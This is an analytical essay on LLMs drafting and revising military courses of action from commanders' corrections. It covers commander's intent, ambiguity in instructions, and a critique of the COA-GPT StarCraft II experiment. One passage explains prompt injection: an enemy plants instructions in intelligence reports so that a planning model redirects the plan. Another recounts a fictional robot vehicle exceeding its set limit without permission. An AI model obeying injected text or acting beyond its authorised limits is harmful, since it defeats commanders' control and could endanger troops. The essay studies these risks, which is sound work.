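# Correcting AI-Written Military Plans by Instruction, and the Risk of Misreading the Commander's Intent

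## What commander's intent is and how an AI-drafted plan is revised

In military planning, a commander decides what an operation is for, and a staff of officers works out how to do it and writes the orders that units carry out. Armed forces have begun to give part of the drafting to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to write in response to instructions. An officer describes the situation, the model writes a plan, and the officer corrects it in ordinary language, usually over several rounds. It is still unclear how well this works. The model may follow an instruction literally but fail to achieve its purpose, or make the latest change correctly but drop something the officer asked for earlier.

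Many military staff already have access to AI tools. On 31 August, the US Defense Department added a version of OpenAI's chatbot to GenAI.mil, its secure AI platform, where military and civilian staff could already use Google's Gemini, according to *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026). The department accredited the chatbot for sensitive but unclassified material. Plans for real operations are normally classified, so the chatbot probably matters more for training and routine staff work than for war plans. NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System, which headquarters use to follow a situation and speed up decisions, was fully operational. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that some 550 people have used it at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre. The US Defense Department lists operational planning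 among its priority uses for AI.

None of this shows how many plans LLMs have drafted. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly runs inside the US military's Maven system, but *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) mentions its use only for analysing intelligence and ranking possible targets. The three South Korean researchers, one of them at the defence ministry, add that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how mature automated planning systems are.

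### Intent and the freedom it leaves

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants when it ends. Subordinates use it to act sensibly when the detailed plan no longer fits. In the U.S. Army's main doctrine on the subject, *Mission Command* (2019), the intent may have three parts. The purpose explains why the operation matters to the larger one it belongs to. The key tasks are what the force as a whole must do. The end state describes the conditions that should hold for the enemy, the ground, civilians and the commander's own troops when the operation finishes. Australian doctrine, as quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), lists method instead of key tasks, alongside purpose and end state. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* recommends the same format as the Australian doctrine.

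In an invented example, a brigade has orders to capture a bridge. The purpose is to get the rest of the division over the river before the enemy's reserves arrive. The key tasks are to take the bridge intact, hold the far bank, and keep the north road free for ambulances. The end state is a division across the river and an enemy too far away to shell the crossing. Army doctrine states that key tasks do not belong to a specific unit, so someone still has to turn "hold the far bank" into an assignment for a particular battalion.

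The Army wants all this in a brief paragraph, in the commander's own words, and clear enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. But in *Commander's Intent*, a paper on what observers saw in training, Army captain Dotterer complains that some company commanders issue such lengthy guidance as their intent that nobody can tell it from the plan.

Intent matters so much because of mission command, in which the superior states the aim and subordinates choose the method. It goes back to the Prussian army's *Auftragstaktik* ("mission-type tactics"). Prussian reformers had noticed that officers at the front often knew more about the battle than the general staff did. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all say they follow it today, and NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy, though practice varies considerably between armies. Under US doctrine, a subordinate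 must depart from orders that no longer make sense, provided the departure serves the intent. An officer who follows an order to the letter but defeats its purpose has therefore failed, and it is reasonable to hold a machine that drafts the plan to the same standard.

### Where the plan comes from

The US Army turns a mission into an order through the military decision-making process (MDMP). *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older Army manual, lists seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, comparison, approval, and orders production. A course of action (COA) is a candidate plan that sets out which units do what, where and why. The staff normally writes more than one, plays each out against the likely enemy response, compares them, and takes the result to the commander for a decision.

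Mission analysis comes before any of that, and it is where most of the understanding gets built. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) breaks it into 18 substeps, far too many in the view of a critique that NDU Press (2018) published. The staff starts with the higher headquarters' order, including the higher commander's intent. It then looks for several things the order may not spell out:

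- implied tasks, which the unit must do to succeed although nobody has ordered them (a brigade that needs a bridge intact has to deal with any explosives on it);
- constraints, such as an area where artillery may not fire;
- assumptions, which the staff is supposed to write down, since an unstated one can be more dangerous than a stated one that turns out wrong.

The commander does a separate analysis at the same time, partly to have a basis for judging the staff's work. The commander does not issue the initial intent for the unit's own operation until substep 15, after the staff has briefed its findings. Course of action (COA) development follows.

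This order matters for AI drafting. If an officer begins by asking an LLM for a course of action, the model starts at step three and depends on the officer to supply what step two would have revealed. Park and colleagues propose using an LLM earlier, in mission analysis, to interpret the higher headquarters' plan. This gives the model more information but also allows errors to enter earlier, and the Center's handbook warns that early mistakes cause more and more trouble as planning goes on.

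### How commanders check that a subordinate has understood

Armies use confirmation briefs to check that subordinate leaders understand their orders. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, a subordinate leader gives the brief right after receiving an order and covers the commander's intent, the unit's own task and purpose, and how its mission relates to those of other units. The commander listens for gaps in their understanding. In the Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a teaching script, a commander explains that the brief also exposes discrepancies between the senior plan and the subordinates' plans.

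In a backbrief, a subordinate explains how he or she understands the order and plans to carry it out. The terms overlap in practice. An older handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned places the first backbrief right when the order is given. Subordinates do not leave until they can tell the commander what he wanted done and why, and name both the stated and the implied missions.

A well-known exchange from the American Civil War shows what a good answer looks like. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman, telling him to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, push into the country behind it, and do what damage he could to its war resources. Grant left him "free to execute it in your own way" but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied within days. He repeated the aim and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks,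 another Union general. The extract of Grant's orders that the Army reprints contains no such instruction. Sherman had worked it out from the purpose, which is much better evidence that he understood the orders than a word-perfect repetition would have been.

In a rehearsal, the operations officer reads out the mission, the commander reads out the intent, and the intelligence officer moves enemy markers across a map or terrain model while each subordinate commander describes what their unit does in response. A recorder notes whatever doesn't fit. *Backbriefs*, an Army appendix on the practice, says that backbriefs find fewer problems than a hands-on rehearsal and that, unfortunately, many task forces use nothing else.

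### One feedback round with a language model

Suppose an LLM now drafts the plan in the bridge example. A feedback round is one cycle in which a human reads the current plan, gives an instruction and receives a revised plan.

A staff officer enters the mission, the commander's intent and any constraints as text, along with data on the situation, including the positions of friendly units, what the staff knows of the enemy, the roads, the river and the time available. The model uses this to write a course of action. The officer reads it and types a correction, such as "move the artillery further back" or "get the tanks across first". The software adds the correction to the guidance, data and first draft, and the model generates a new version of the plan from all of it. COA-GPT, a research system that drafts plans for a simulated battle, went through two rounds of correction like this.

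In the last step, a human staff officer would mark changes on the existing plan with a red pen, but the model writes the entire plan out again unless the software confines the change to a marked passage. A paragraph the officer was happy with then stays the same only if the model reproduces it. The model also doesn't normally learn anything lasting from the exchange. It can use only what remains of the first hour's discussion in its input, and in a long session some software shortens or drops the older parts to make room.

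The model also lacks most of what lets a human subordinate work from a brief paragraph of intent. It has never trained with this commander. In the Marine Corps University's *2-29 The Cmdr's Intent*, another teaching script, the length and detail of an intent statement depend on the recipients' operational experience and on how long they have worked with the commander, since old colleagues need fewer words. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) likewise traces mission command to education and shared experience, which produce unwritten knowledge. The model also cannot inspect the riverbank or see the commander's reaction when somebody mentions the north road.

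Some of the gap is easy to close. The Army publishes much of its doctrine openly, so a commercial model has probably met the standard vocabulary in training, and a staff can paste in its own procedures. But Army doctrine tells commanders never to repeat in a mission order anything that standing procedures cover or that the force commonly understands. A well-written order therefore deliberately omits much of what an outsider would need, and an LLM given that order fills in the missing information with whatever its training makes likely. Whether a machine can receive intent at all is disputed. Hepworth and colleagues doubt that every principle of mission command carries over, while Jensen and Kwon are more hopeful, provided soldier and machine share enough points of reference.

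### Four ways the plan can go wrong

Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, offer a simple way to locate a failure. They study one language model passing work to another, but the same chain fits an officer writing to a model:

intended task → message → inferred task → action

The sender puts an intended task into words, and the receiver infers a task from those words and acts on it. Yang and colleagues score the receiver's interpretation and execution separately. Interpretation fails if the inferred task is not equivalent to the intended one, and execution fails if the action scores below a set threshold. Interpretation risk is the probability that this receiver will infer the wrong task from this message, and capability risk is the probability that it will fail *given* that it has inferred the right one. In their example, the question is "Who designed this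 building?" A receiver that replies with a profession has misinterpreted the question, while one that names the wrong architect has understood it but answered incorrectly.

The inferred task is hard to study because nobody can see it. Yang and colleagues approximated it with a separate multiple-choice test, in which the model read the message and chose between the correct task, a closely related one, and "none of these/unclear". They note that this does not directly observe which task the model infers while working. Still, different models made errors at clearly different rates on identical messages, and the ranking of the models changed from one dataset to another. The tasks were not military, but if the pattern holds for planning, an officer on GenAI.mil who has learned to phrase instructions for Gemini can't assume that the same phrasing will work on ChatGPT.

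A model misreads an instruction when it infers the wrong task from it. For example, an officer types "make sure the enemy can't use the bridge", meaning that troops should guard it, and the model plans to blow it up.

An execution error occurs one step later. The revised plan correctly aims to seize the bridge intact, but it has the assault company march thirty kilometres in two hours, which is not feasible.

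The officer's next step depends on this distinction. Better wording can correct a misreading, and Yang and colleagues found that guided rewrites cut errors on their multiple-choice test by 44 percent relative to the original messages. Rewording will do little for the marching company's plan, where someone has to check the distance. But a bad plan doesn't always show which of the two problems produced it, and a misreading doesn't always produce a bad plan. If the bridge plan happens to suit the commander's purpose this time, the model's misreading of the task stays hidden until a later round reveals it.

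An omission is something the guidance requires but the plan leaves out. Here the plan captures the bridge but assigns no unit to hold the far bank. The cause may be a misreading or a slip in execution. Either way, every sentence in the plan can be correct, so the officer will find the omission only by checking the plan against each key task in the intent.

Plan drift is unrequested change that builds up over several rounds of revision until the plan has moved away from guidance already given. For example, a commander reserves the north road for ambulances at the start, then makes three corrections that concern only artillery. By the fourth draft, the fuel convoys are on the north road.

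## Why a written instruction can be misread: arguments from language and doctrine

A better model would fix misreadings that are the model's fault, but it might not help much when the problem is in the words of the correction. Freestone (2026), in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, attributes misreadings to the words. His paper, published by the Australian Army Research Centre, concludes that armies should keep LLMs away from high-stakes work however good the models become.

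### Freestone's argument

Freestone starts by defining communication very broadly, as a sender's attempt to command a receiver, where command is any way of controlling another's behaviour without direct force. By this definition, a hissing cat commands its rival to go away, and someone passing on gossip commands the listener, because he hopes to change what the listener will do later.

The definition comes from biology. Sending a signal takes time and energy, so it has to benefit the sender. Bees in a hive are close relatives with the same interests, so their signals about where to find pollen are honest and clear. But a threatened cat benefits from a false signal, such as looking bigger than it is. People use the same language with relatives, allies and rivals, so Freestone expects language to suit both honesty and deceit, and therefore to be ambiguous.

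This is the weakest step, because a staff officer correcting a plan is not the software's rival and has no reason to be vague. Freestone also says that people in a military organisation largely share the same interests. But he gives a more mundane and more convincing explanation for ambiguity, which is that it is efficient. Speakers can express many meanings with a small stock of common words if listeners can work out from the context which one is meant.

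He then compares systems of communication by how complex and how ambiguous their commands are, and by how much context the receiver needs. Everyday language, military communication and programming languages can all carry very complex commands, so they differ only in ambiguity and context. A programming language has almost no ambiguity, and the programmer must spell out everything the computer needs. Everyday language is always somewhat ambiguous and leaves a lot to context. Military communication falls in between, because armies use standard vocabulary, fixed formats for orders and the habit of reading messages back, but still depend on what soldiers know from their common training.

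Freestone borrows the psychologist Steven Pinker's list of features that make everyday language unsuitable as code. Words have several meanings, speakers leave obvious inferences unstated, and "she" or "that" refers to different things at different moments. Corrections to a plan are full of such language. For example, "Put it back where it was and move them up behind that ridge" makes sense only to someone who has followed the discussion and is looking at the map.

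Programming languages are an odd standard for military orders, though, because mission command requires that subordinates have room to adapt, and an order as explicit as computer code would leave them none. Ambiguity becomes a problem when a subordinate can't tell what result the commander wants.

Freestone also appeals to history. From the 1960s many programmers hoped that people would one day program computers in plain English, but this didn't happen, mainly because of ambiguity and missing context. This evidence is now out of date. According to *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), an essay in Small Wars Journal by James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College, Anthropic's models already write as much as 80 percent of their own code. Plain language evidently works well enough to get a machine to do exact work. But a programmer can run the code, see that it does the wrong thing and ask for another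 version, while a staff can only wargame a plan against an enemy whose behaviour it has guessed.

His other worry is that an LLM receives instructions and information through the same channel, whereas ordinary software keeps them apart. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a document that the model will read, which is called prompt injection. This matters for planning because an officer may paste in intelligence reports and the division's order along with the correction. An enemy who gets text into one of those reports might redirect the plan. Even without an enemy, the model might follow instructions in the division's order that were meant for someone else.

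Freestone concludes that language won't improve as the models do. He would restrict LLMs to low-stakes, non-operational tasks such as summarising, translating and searching databases. High stakes begin at "moderate" on the Australian Defence Force's five-level scale of consequences, so a plan for a real operation would surely count as high-stakes. He also doesn't think it is enough for a machine to be as reliable as a human listener, because people take care partly to avoid being punished or shamed, and a model can't be punished or shamed.

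Yet he also recommends back briefs for AI agents that do planning, and human review of their recommendations, which would make little sense if they should do no serious planning at all. His argument is much stronger against a system that acts on an instruction than against one that drafts something for an officer to review. If the officer notices a misreading, correcting it takes one more round of feedback.

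### "Cover the north bridge"

Suppose the invented river crossing includes a second bridge, five kilometres north of the one the brigade must capture. Enemy reserves could use it to reach the brigade's side of the river and attack the division while it waits to cross. The reviewer sees that the draft ignores this bridge and types "cover the north bridge". That instruction has at least four reasonable interpretations.

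| Reading | Plan it produces | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Watch it | A few scouts or a drone report anything that crosses. Almost everyone stays with the main attack. | Whether another unit is ready to act on the report |
| Fire on it | Artillery and anti-tank weapons aim at the bridge from a distance. Nobody stands on it. | Whether the division needs the bridge afterwards |
| Occupy it | An infantry company digs in at both ends. | How many troops the commander will spare |
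| Screen it | A light, mobile force spreads out on the far side to give early warning and harass the enemy. | How much warning the division needs |

All four plans are reasonable. The commander's intent helps a little in choosing between them. Its stated purpose is to get the division across before the enemy's reserves arrive, which counts against merely watching the bridge unless someone can respond. The end state requires the enemy to be too far away to shell the crossing, which favours placing a force on the far side.

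It doesn't settle much else. The order to take a bridge intact concerns the other bridge, so the model can't tell whether artillery may wreck this one. The intent also doesn't specify how many soldiers the north bridge is worth. Sending a hundred soldiers there leaves a hundred fewer for the main crossing, and the commander probably has a firm but unwritten view about that trade.

A longer correction would do better: "Cover the north bridge so that no enemy vehicle crosses before midnight, and keep it intact because we need it tomorrow." This rules out plans that only watch the bridge and plans that destroy it. The planner can still choose between occupying the bridge and screening it with enough firepower to stop vehicles, but mission command is supposed to leave that sort of choice open.

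Military vocabulary can make misreading more likely. In US Army usage, "cover" is also the name of a security task in which a force strong enough to fight on its own operates away from the main body. If an officer uses the word casually, a model that applies the doctrinal definition might send far more troops than the officer intended.

The model might also repeat the officer's wording without resolving the ambiguity. If the new draft contains the line "B Company covers the north bridge", the officer sees the phrase he typed and moves on, and B Company receives an ambiguous order. Only a backbrief in different words would reveal which bridge plan the draft was based on, if any.

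### Whether general knowledge fills the gap

Freestone argues that nobody can extract a commander's unstated intentions from the command alone. He quotes military researchers who give the example of wanting to avoid casualties, which orders seldom mention. But an LLM can also draw on the enormous amount of text it was trained on, including a great deal about war, so nobody needs to explain to it that commanders want to keep their soldiers alive.

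Pinker gives a similar example. Ralph is an elephant, and elephants have tusks. A human reader assumes that Ralph has his own tusks and doesn't share a pair with the rest of the species, but someone has to specify this for a traditional program. LLMs handle it easily, so the old contrast between people and computers on common sense no longer holds.

Other kinds of context are harder for an LLM to obtain. Freestone lists the physical surroundings, the speakers' shared culture, and what they have already said. An LLM has a good deal of information about the culture, but it depends on what remains in its input for the other two. None of this necessarily includes the commander's private priorities.

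In *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) distinguish explicit intent, which the commander writes down, from implicit intent, which includes everything the commander leaves unsaid, such as expectations, limits and a picture of the ideal solution. They point out that two commanders could issue the same statement and mean very different things by it. If that is right, no amount of general knowledge can be enough for a model, because it could know what most commanders would mean by "cover" and still not know whether this commander is an exception.

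This is the most convincing version of Freestone's case, but it supports a narrower conclusion than his. The model needs information about a particular commander, and people can provide some of it. Orvis and colleagues developed a folding card to help commanders do this with soldiers. The commander invents a scenario and asks "what if" questions about it, then compares the subordinates' answers and reasoning with his or her own. In a trial with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, shared understanding of the commander's intent improved after two hours of use. A commander could hold the same conversation with an LLM and paste the record into later sessions, but the trial involved only soldiers, so we don't know whether a model would benefit as much.

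Freestone accepts that more context would help. Further training on military tasks, jargon and doctrine should make a model more likely to interpret commands correctly, and a model that learned across sessions could pick up a user's habits of speech. But for plausible security reasons, he wants the Army to freeze its models when it deploys them, and to restrict even their memory within a session until it has better ways to audit that memory. This policy would deprive the models of some of the context whose absence makes him distrust them.

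### How well people do

Comparing LLMs with a subordinate who always understands the commander's intent would be unfair. An Army officer's experiment with four active-duty US battalions, published in 2000, showed how far real subordinates fall short of that standard.

Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order, including a statement of intent. Each commander's four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back. Two unexpected situations followed. In one, events prevented a company from carrying out its assigned task, but it could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders described the response they expected, then judged what their subordinates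 proposed.

The responses matched in 17 of 32 cases, or 53 percent, and that count is generous. In three of the matches, the company commander had misunderstood the situation and reached the expected answer by luck. In another three, the battalion commander accepted a substantially different decision because the company commander's reasoning was broadly right. Excluding those six leaves 11 matches in 32 cases, or 34 percent.

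The company commanders who missed the intent generally didn't refer to the intent statement. Some stuck to their assigned task even when events elsewhere endangered the larger operation, and some disagreed with their battalion commander about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant. They had all briefed their plans back beforehand, so a backbrief evidently doesn't guarantee understanding once the situation changes. Time spent working for the same commander, which ranged from a week to 21 months, made no apparent difference. With only 16 company commanders, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, but the result suggests that soldiers don't absorb implicit intent just by spending time with a commander.

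These numbers measure how well company commanders predicted what their superior would want in a situation the order hadn't foreseen. That is harder than working out what "cover the north bridge" means, so the numbers are not a misreading rate for plain instructions. But mission command requires subordinates to make such predictions, and anyone who wants to hold an LLM to that standard should know how often trained officers fail to meet it.

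A plain instruction can also fail. At the Battle of Balaklava on 25 October 1854, the British commander, Lord Raglan, saw Russian troops preparing to remove British guns from captured positions. According to History Revealed's *The Charge of the Light Brigade*, Raglan was anxious to match the record of his mentor, the Duke of Wellington, who had never lost a gun. He ordered the cavalry to advance rapidly to the front and try to stop the enemy "carrying away the guns".

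According to Hibbert, Raglan meant the guns on the Causeway Heights, which the cavalry couldn't see from the valley. The cavalry commanders were unsure which guns he meant, the National Army Museum explains, and the Light Brigade charged the only ones in view, a Russian battery at the end of a heavily defended valley.

Raglan's order stated a purpose, but understanding it depended on a view that only he had. The order's mention of guns being carried away was a clue that it didn't mean the Russian guns at the end of the valley, since the Russians were unlikely to be removing their own. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, this was also the fourth order to the cavalry, whose commander was still waiting for infantry after an earlier one. An officer making the third or fourth correction to an AI-drafted plan may make the same mistake as Raglan, because he can see the map and remembers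 why he wants the change, while the model receives only one line of text.

### The case for commanding machines through intent

Armies function even though people misunderstand one another this often, so perhaps machines don't need perfect instructions either. Cody Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, argues that armed forces should treat AI agents as subordinates. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) says he has led a group of agents in his basement since 2023, and that dozens of them now search for underpriced computer hardware within his stated intent, even when he is unreachable. He says he knows that agents can receive intent because he "failed at it, refined it, and eventually learned it".

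Nichols's approach answers Freestone better than a claim that language is clear would, because armies already work with imperfect language. They learn what each subordinate can do and adjust orders and authority accordingly. Nichols wants commanders to do the same with models by studying a model's record task by task, writing intent that suits its abilities, and extending trust as they watch it work. The record can be peculiar. He notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. A commander who knows about such gaps can plan around them.

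The evidence is thin, as Nichols mostly admits. His project is a hobby, nobody audits it, and a failure costs him only his own money. He doesn't report how often his agents misread him, or how that rate changed as he got better at instructing them. His agents look for bargains on graphics cards, and their results are unusually easy to check. He also retrains his own models and decides when to replace them. An officer using a commercial chatbot on GenAI.mil can't do either, so what the officer learns about one version may not hold for the next.

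Hepworth and colleagues offer a more formal version of the idea, which they call meaningful human command. The human delegates authority through the commander's intent, and the machine chooses its own actions within set limits. They contrast this with meaningful human control, in which a person supervises a machine directly and can step in. Another researcher had earlier answered "yes and no" to whether commander's intent could apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues change that to "yes", though they still rule out mutual trust.

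They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander tells it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to report with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without permission, and the commander approves afterwards.

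The story illustrates disciplined initiative well, but it proves little because the same people invented both the robot and the commander who agrees with it. A real vehicle that had misread the purpose could break the same limit with equal confidence. The commander's instructions in the story are also far more precise than "cover the north bridge". Hepworth and colleagues say that for real missions, the intent would have to be encoded in a form the machine can act on. They also acknowledge that researchers have neither defined nor measured machine understanding, so their "yes" is more a design goal than a finding.

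Lacey goes further than either, expecting AI agents to fight the opening battles of future wars within the commander's intent, too fast for humans to intervene. But the intent he imagines is "likely tens of thousands of pages long", and it includes moral limits that earlier plans could leave to human judgment. Here he concedes a good deal to Freestone, because if the machine can't infer what is left unsaid, somebody has to write it all down. The intent is then no longer a brief paragraph that soldiers can remember, and no reviewer could check a draft plan against a document of that size.

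### What would decide between them

Nichols and Freestone disagree less than their slogans suggest. Nichols would start using LLMs in intelligence and cyber operations and stop before physical force. Freestone would keep them out of operational work altogether, so the disagreement is largely about operational uses short of physical force. Part of it is about values, which no experiment can settle. Freestone demands more reliability from a machine than from a person, while Nichols asks for a commander who understands the risk and takes responsibility for it.

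An experiment could test whether better models and more practice reduce misreading, or whether language limits how far it can be reduced. It could reuse the battalion study's design. A commander would write an order and give it to both the company commanders and an LLM. The commander would record the response he or she wants to each surprise, then judge the company commanders' and the LLM's responses without knowing who wrote them. In some trials, the LLM would also receive a record of two hours of "what if" discussion with that commander.

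If Freestone is right, newer models should write more competent plans but hardly improve at choosing the one the commander meant, whereas if Nichols is right, a model should get better at choosing as it and the commander get used to each other. Experiments on vague instructions partly measure how well models choose the intended plan, but comparing models with real subordinates also matters, because a model wouldn't have to be very good to beat the subordinates' 34 percent.

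Nichols has proposed year-long pilots in which about half a dozen officers would each command a unit of agents alongside ten humans, and keep records of the mission orders, the agents' taskings and every human intervention. Those records would be valuable for studying misread instructions, but only if the officers also wrote down what they meant before they saw what the agents did. Otherwise a commander who likes the result may decide it was what he wanted all along, as some of the battalion commanders did.

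## The COA-GPT experiment: two rounds of commander feedback in a simulated battle

In early 2024, Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory tested whether an LLM could draft a battle plan and then revise it when a commander typed a correction (*COA-GPT*, 2024). They had the model plan a river crossing against a computer-controlled enemy, gave it two corrections, and simulated the battle with the plans from before and after each one. This appears to be the first direct test of the whole process of drafting, correction and revision. The plans scored better after each correction. But the corrections were so explicit that the experiment mostly tested whether the model does what it is told, which is much easier than working out what a commander wants.

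### How COA-GPT writes a plan

COA-GPT consists of written instructions and some software around a commercial model. Goecks and Waytowich trained no model of their own. They used two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-4 Turbo for the text-only runs and a version of GPT-4 with vision for the runs that also included a satellite image with the forces marked on it. Both models are long out of date, so their scores are poor evidence of what current models can do. The experiment's design is still worth studying because anyone who repeats it with a newer model will face the same choices.

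The researchers told the model in its system prompt, or standing instructions, that it assists military commanders, who will describe the mission, the terrain and the forces on both sides. The model then writes one or more courses of action. Each has a name, an order for every friendly unit, and an overview explaining why the plan is feasible in the time available, worth what it would take to carry out, able to accomplish the mission, and different from the alternatives.

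The prompt also includes only five sentences of doctrine. They list six forms of maneuver, such as envelopment and frontal attack, along with four offensive tasks and three defensive ones, but they don't define any of these or mention commander's intent. The model probably already knew the listed doctrine from its training.

The model can give a unit only two kinds of order. An attack-move order sends the unit to a point on the map, fighting anything it meets on the way. An engage order sends it after a specific enemy unit. Each unit gets one order before the battle starts and follows it to the end, so the model cannot order a unit to wait, withdraw, or cross only after the enemy's artillery is gone.

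The researchers' sample plan in the prompt contains two mistakes. It uses a third command, which isn't on the permitted list, and its order for an aviation unit has the ID number of the infantry unit listed above it. Goecks and Waytowich don't report whether the model copied either mistake. These are small errors, but a staff officer could easily make similar ones by pasting an old order into a chatbot as an example, leaving it unclear whether the model should follow the rule or the example.

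### The TigerClaw battle

The battle takes place in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, on a custom map called TigerClaw. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) explain in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* that they adapted a game because they couldn't find a military simulator with all the features they needed, such as running faster than real time and on many computers at once. They modified the game's units to resemble real ones. For example, a siege tank represents an M1A2 Abrams. They also cite an earlier comparison of ten games with ten military command tasks, which found that real tasks differ greatly from many of the games used to develop AI, mostly because games have fixed rules that an AI can exploit.

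The friendly side had 16 units: nine armor, three mechanized infantry, two aviation, one mortar and one reconnaissance. The enemy had 17, including 12 mechanized infantry, two artillery and one aviation. The model received the type and position of every unit on both sides, so it had perfect intelligence. The enemy was also passive. Its ground units moved to fixed positions around the crossings and fired at whatever came into range, while its aviation unit flew a fixed patrol route.

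The mission text gave the model its key tasks: cross the river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and finally seize an objective called Lion East. It also implied an end state, but it left out the purpose, so the model had none to understand or misread. The scenario, which Army experts wrote at a course for captains, does have a purpose. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), the friendly force is a supporting effort. It defeats the defenders so that the main force can pass through its lines and continue the attack. An officer who knew this might care a great deal about which crossings were open at the end, and how soon.

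### Two scripted corrections

COA-GPT draws each draft on a map and adds a short summary, so that a person can look at it and type a comment. To keep the comparison fair in the experiment, Goecks and Waytowich applied the same two comments to every plan they corrected, rather than responding to each plan's particular faults.

The first correction was "Make sure both our aviation units directly engage the enemy aviation unit." In Goecks and Waytowich's illustrated example, the model's first draft sends forces over the bridges and against various enemy units. The revised plan sends both aviation units after the enemy's only aviation unit.

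The second correction began "Make sure only our Scout unit is commanded to control Bridge Bobcat" and gave the bridge's coordinates. It then told the model to split the other units, except the aviation, into two groups and move them towards the two enemy artillery units, and it named the command to use. The revised plan followed these instructions, and the aviation units kept their target from the first round.

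This is the study's only evidence on whether earlier guidance survives a later revision. It is encouraging but weak, because it is a single example and the second correction mentions the aviation units to exempt them, which puts their existing task back in the prompt. A series of ten corrections that never mentioned aviation would be a much harder test of plan drift.

The two corrections determine almost the entire plan. The first sets what two of the 16 friendly units will do, and the second sends one unit to the bridge and the remaining 13 towards the artillery. After two rounds, a human has chosen every unit's target, leaving the model only to assign the 13 units to groups. Mission command is supposed to give subordinates far more freedom.

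The second correction also has a problem that Goecks and Waytowich don't mention. The mission ends with the capture of Lion East, but each unit can have only one order, and the correction doesn't send any unit there. Unless the enemy artillery happens to be on the objective, a model that follows the correction exactly will produce a plan in which no unit has orders to take it. The officer would have caused this omission, and a good human subordinate would probably have asked about it. The model wasn't instructed to raise such conflicts.

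### What the results were

Goecks and Waytowich tested text-only and vision versions of COA-GPT, each before any correction, after one correction and after two. They generated five plans for each of these six variants and simulated each plan ten times, for a total of 30 plans and 300 battles.

They compared the results with those of four programs from an earlier study, each of which had learned the scenario by trial and error over about 112,000 simulated battles. They also had a human expert play the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard, using the same two kinds of order but issuing new ones throughout the battle.

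Even without corrections, the text-only version scored higher on average than all four programs, while the vision version did about as well. The average score rose with each round of correction and the results varied less. After correction, the vision version also beat the programs. The best variant's average was 3.4 percent below the human expert's. COA-GPT needed only seconds to write a plan.

However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the programs did, even after both corrections. The human expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemies. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT's losses may come from giving each unit one order at the start, while the programs and the human could react as the battle developed. This is plausible, and they could have tested it by limiting the human to one order per unit as well. That would also have compared planning ability more fairly, since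 part of the human's advantage may have been skill at playing the game.

The evidence is weaker than the number of battles suggests. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, and in this scenario nearly all the randomness comes from small variations in weapon speed. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge that the variation in their results therefore comes from differences between the plans. Simulating one plan ten times adds little, so the effective sample for each variant is closer to five plans than to 50 battles.

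The smaller variation in results after the corrections is also unsurprising, since five drafts will become more alike if they all receive the same detailed orders. The people who wrote the corrections knew the map and the enemy's behavior, so they should get some of the credit for the higher average. The experiment lacks a control in which the model rewrites its plan twice without advice, which would show how much of the gain came from having another try. Giving the model bad advice would also have been useful, because a drop in scores would have been good evidence that the model does what it is told.

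### Obedience and intent

Goecks and Waytowich conclude that COA-GPT "successfully followed the commander's intent conveyed via textual feedback". They say the change after the first correction reflects the commander's intent to prioritize air superiority. But the correction names the units and their target without mentioning air superiority. The researchers supplied that intent afterwards, when they described the result.

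The commander might equally have wanted to protect the tanks while they were on the bridges. Both purposes lead to the same order at the start of the battle, so the model can follow that order without identifying the purpose behind it. If the enemy aircraft flew away from the crossing, a commander who wanted air superiority would chase it, while one who wanted to protect the tanks would keep the aviation close to them. The battalion commanders in the older experiment at least stated beforehand what they expected.

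The limited choice of orders also removed most of the opportunities for misreading. "Control Bridge Bobcat", the northern bridge in this scenario, is about as vague as "cover the north bridge". Either could mean watching the bridge, occupying it or firing on it. But in COA-GPT, watching and occupying both become an attack-move order to the same place, and firing on the bridge is impossible because an engage order needs an enemy unit as its target. An officer who corrects a plan written in prose doesn't have this protection.

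Goecks and Waytowich don't even report how many instructions the model followed or broke. They could have counted easily, because COA-GPT writes its plans in a structured format that lists an order for each unit. A short program could check the 20 corrected plans to see whether both aviation units had the right target, whether only the scout went to Bobcat, and whether everything else headed for the artillery. The average score doesn't measure obedience, because it could rise when the model ignores half of a helpful correction or fall when the model faithfully carries out a bad one.

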